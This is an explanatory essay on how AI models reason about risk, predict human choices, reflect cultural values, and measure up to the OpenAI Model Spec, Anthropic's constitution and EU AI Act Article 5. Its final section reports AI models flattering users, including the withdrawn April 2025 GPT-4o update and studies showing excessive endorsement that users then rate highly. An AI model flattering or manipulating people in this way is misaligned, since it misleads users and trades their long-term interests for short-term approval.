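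More advanced models were more rational in their beliefs and more humanlike in their preferences. Forecasting tasks showed the difference in beliefs. If a quantity averages 100, has just reached 120, and on average keeps half of any deviation from its average into the next period, the correct forecast is 110. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if deviations lasted longer than they do, which in this example would mean a forecast such as 116. The larger models' forecasts were close to correct.

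Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models are better at working out the statistics, and that training on human ratings makes their preferences more like people's. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe the products on sale in late 2026. The study also used only six preference questions. Many of its problems appear in textbooks with their answers, so a model may have learned the answer without the reasoning.

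The split would matter to the budgeting assistant if newer models share it. A user who dislikes losses may be entitled to have her caution respected because she has to live with the result, but a language model's preference for a sure gain doesn't deserve the same respect, since the money isn't its own. If its advice about her shares changes when she writes "I would lose $2,000" instead of "I would keep $3,000", her decision ends up depending on how she worded her message.

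Telling a model to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers modestly more rational. Adding useful information to that instruction didn't work. The instruction also has the drawback of applying the same attitude to risk to every user, including those who would stand by Allais's choices. The assistant could ask a user how she feels about a possible loss and check that its advice stays the same when it describes the options differently.

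### Predicting people as more rational than they are

An assistant also needs to predict what people will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to predict thousands of choices that people had made between gambles in an earlier experiment. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would choose the gamble with the highest average payoff more often than people actually did.

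A system with this fault could make the opposite mistake from an overbearing one. It might infer a good reason for the $130 electricity bill, such as loyalty, when the user had simply never compared prices. In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer people's preferences from their choices, and the models' conclusions closely matched those of human observers. People also tend to assume that others choose sensibly, so the models' interpretations seem natural, but they may still be wrong.

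Developers can make models better at predicting human choices by training them on suitable data. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than most specialised theories. But identifying which choices are errors still requires a normative assumption, even when a model predicts people well.

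### Whose values do the answers resemble?

Researchers have tested AI models' cultural values by giving the models surveys that people in many countries have already answered. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to GPT models. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the models', with a correlation of −0.70. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five versions of GPT and found their answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

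Several stages of development could produce this result. Much of the training text is in English, and the raters may come from only a few countries. Training combines these raters' views roughly by the Borda rule.

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person from a particular country would. For the later models, this brought the answers closer to the country's values in 71 to 81 percent of countries. The method is easy to apply, but a national average is a poor guide to one user's values.

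Critics doubt that surveys of AI models' values measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question. A model that matched a culture on some issues didn't reliably match it on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found a similar problem with a popular political questionnaire. Models often gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. One survey therefore isn't enough to conclude that a model has Swedish values, or that a later version has lost them.

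The criticism is less damaging to studies of people using a model for an ordinary task. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces on subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans. When an Indian participant began to describe a favourite food or holiday, the program tended to suggest pizza or Christmas. The suggestions also sped up the Americans more, because they had less to correct.

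The Indian participants were free to reject the suggestions, and some may have liked the result. But a suggestion that is slightly quicker to accept than to replace works like a default. If millions of people accept such suggestions every day, Mill's "experiments in living" may become rarer without anyone deciding that they should. The experiment was small and covered writing in English, so it doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere, or whether people's opinions change along with their writing.

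### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

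OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses the choice between correcting people and respecting them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks paternalism. A model may consider how the user would respond if she had more information or thought longer, and may raise this with her, for instance by pointing out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

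Under this rule, preference purification can justify a model asking the user but not acting for her, which fits the evidence on reconsidered choices.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and place the order if she says yes. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because her instruction was about her own impulses. If she says from the start that she wants the cake despite her earlier instruction, the model should order it.

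Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, by setting rules that are hard to undo. This makes sense for people who know their own weaknesses. Gamblers in several countries can bar themselves from betting sites for a fixed period that they can't cut short, and the bar would be of little use if one message could lift it. But refusing a user's direct instruction is justified only if it's certain that she hasn't simply changed her mind. A delay that she chose beforehand, such as a day's wait before any sale of her shares, would protect her from a passing impulse and still let her change her mind.

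OpenAI also tries to avoid moralising. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model asked to write a business plan for a tobacco company should do so without first asking the user to justify the request. The company argues that if its models followed instructions only when they judged them good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality" on a very broad scale. It can't avoid this altogether, because someone has to decide which requests a model refuses and how it behaves without instructions. But letting users change most defaults reduces how much the company decides for them.

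OpenAI adapts the style of its models' replies to culture more readily than their substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its guidance on style because style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. Objectivity is a firmer default. If a user who has said she is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should give her the arguments on both sides unless she explicitly asks for a partisan view. OpenAI's "red lines" limit adaptation further. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), they rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, and the 2026 update left them unchanged.

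Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies less on rules and more on describing the character and judgment Claude should have. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude is meant to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Mill would also have favoured her autonomy, but without weighing it against her welfare.

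Anthropic's constitution gives the user's long-term wellbeing a larger role than OpenAI's rules do. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and accepts reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn. The constitution also has a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, but applies to each conversation.

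Anthropic asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions and religions would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's October update similarly tells models to follow relevant social norms. When the norm itself is the problem, such as one that lets a father claim his daughter's wages, both documents leave the decision to the model's judgment, within limits on harm to others.

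### What European law forbids

A company can rewrite the promises in these documents, but it can't change the limits in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

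Applied to a budgeting assistant, the two bans would probably work out as follows:

| What the assistant does | Does Article 5 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Invents a deadline so that the user puts her life savings into a failing fund | Probably, since it deceives her and the harm is grave |
| Detects that she is deep in debt and steers her into a ruinous loan | Probably, since it exploits her economic situation |
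| Invents a deadline so that she pays $10 a month more for electricity | Probably not, since the harm is small, though consumer law may forbid it |
| Tells her that it will switch her supplier unless she objects | No, since it hides nothing and she can refuse |
| Shows her videos that she watches for hours and regrets | Unclear, since someone would have to prove both manipulation and significant harm |

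Engagement-driven feeds routinely do what the last row describes. Everyone is sometimes impulsive or inattentive, but Article 5 doesn't list these traits among the vulnerabilities it covers. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That helps people who look for it, but the company can leave the profiled feed as the default.

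### Do the models follow the rules?

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec. Earlier in the year, OpenAI published tests in which its newer models complied with the Spec better than older ones. OpenAI attributes most of the gain to real improvement, and part of it to testing old models against rules written after they were trained.

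Flattery is the clearest gap between what AI companies promise and how their models behave. OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Yet in April 2025, it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The ratings had much the same effect as clicks in a feed, because people reward what pleases them at the time.

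The problem extended beyond one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, but they rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would teach its model to break the company's own rules on honesty and people's long-term interests. In the experiment on charity donations, ChatGPT challenged no one, which fits the same pattern. All these results predate the October rules, so they don't show how well newer models follow those rules.

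A model that suggests Christmas to someone describing an Indian festival isn't adapting to her culture, but this evidence is harder to compare with the rules because Agarwal and colleagues tested an older model in a tool that completed sentences. OpenAI's new rule on personalisation would be easier to check. It says, as quoted by Clubic, that the user should never have to wonder whether she would have had a better answer without personalisation. A researcher could ask a model the same question with and without a user's history, then have people judge the answers without knowing which is which. If a Democrat gets a weaker account of the opposing argument whenever the model remembers her politics, the model is breaking the rule.
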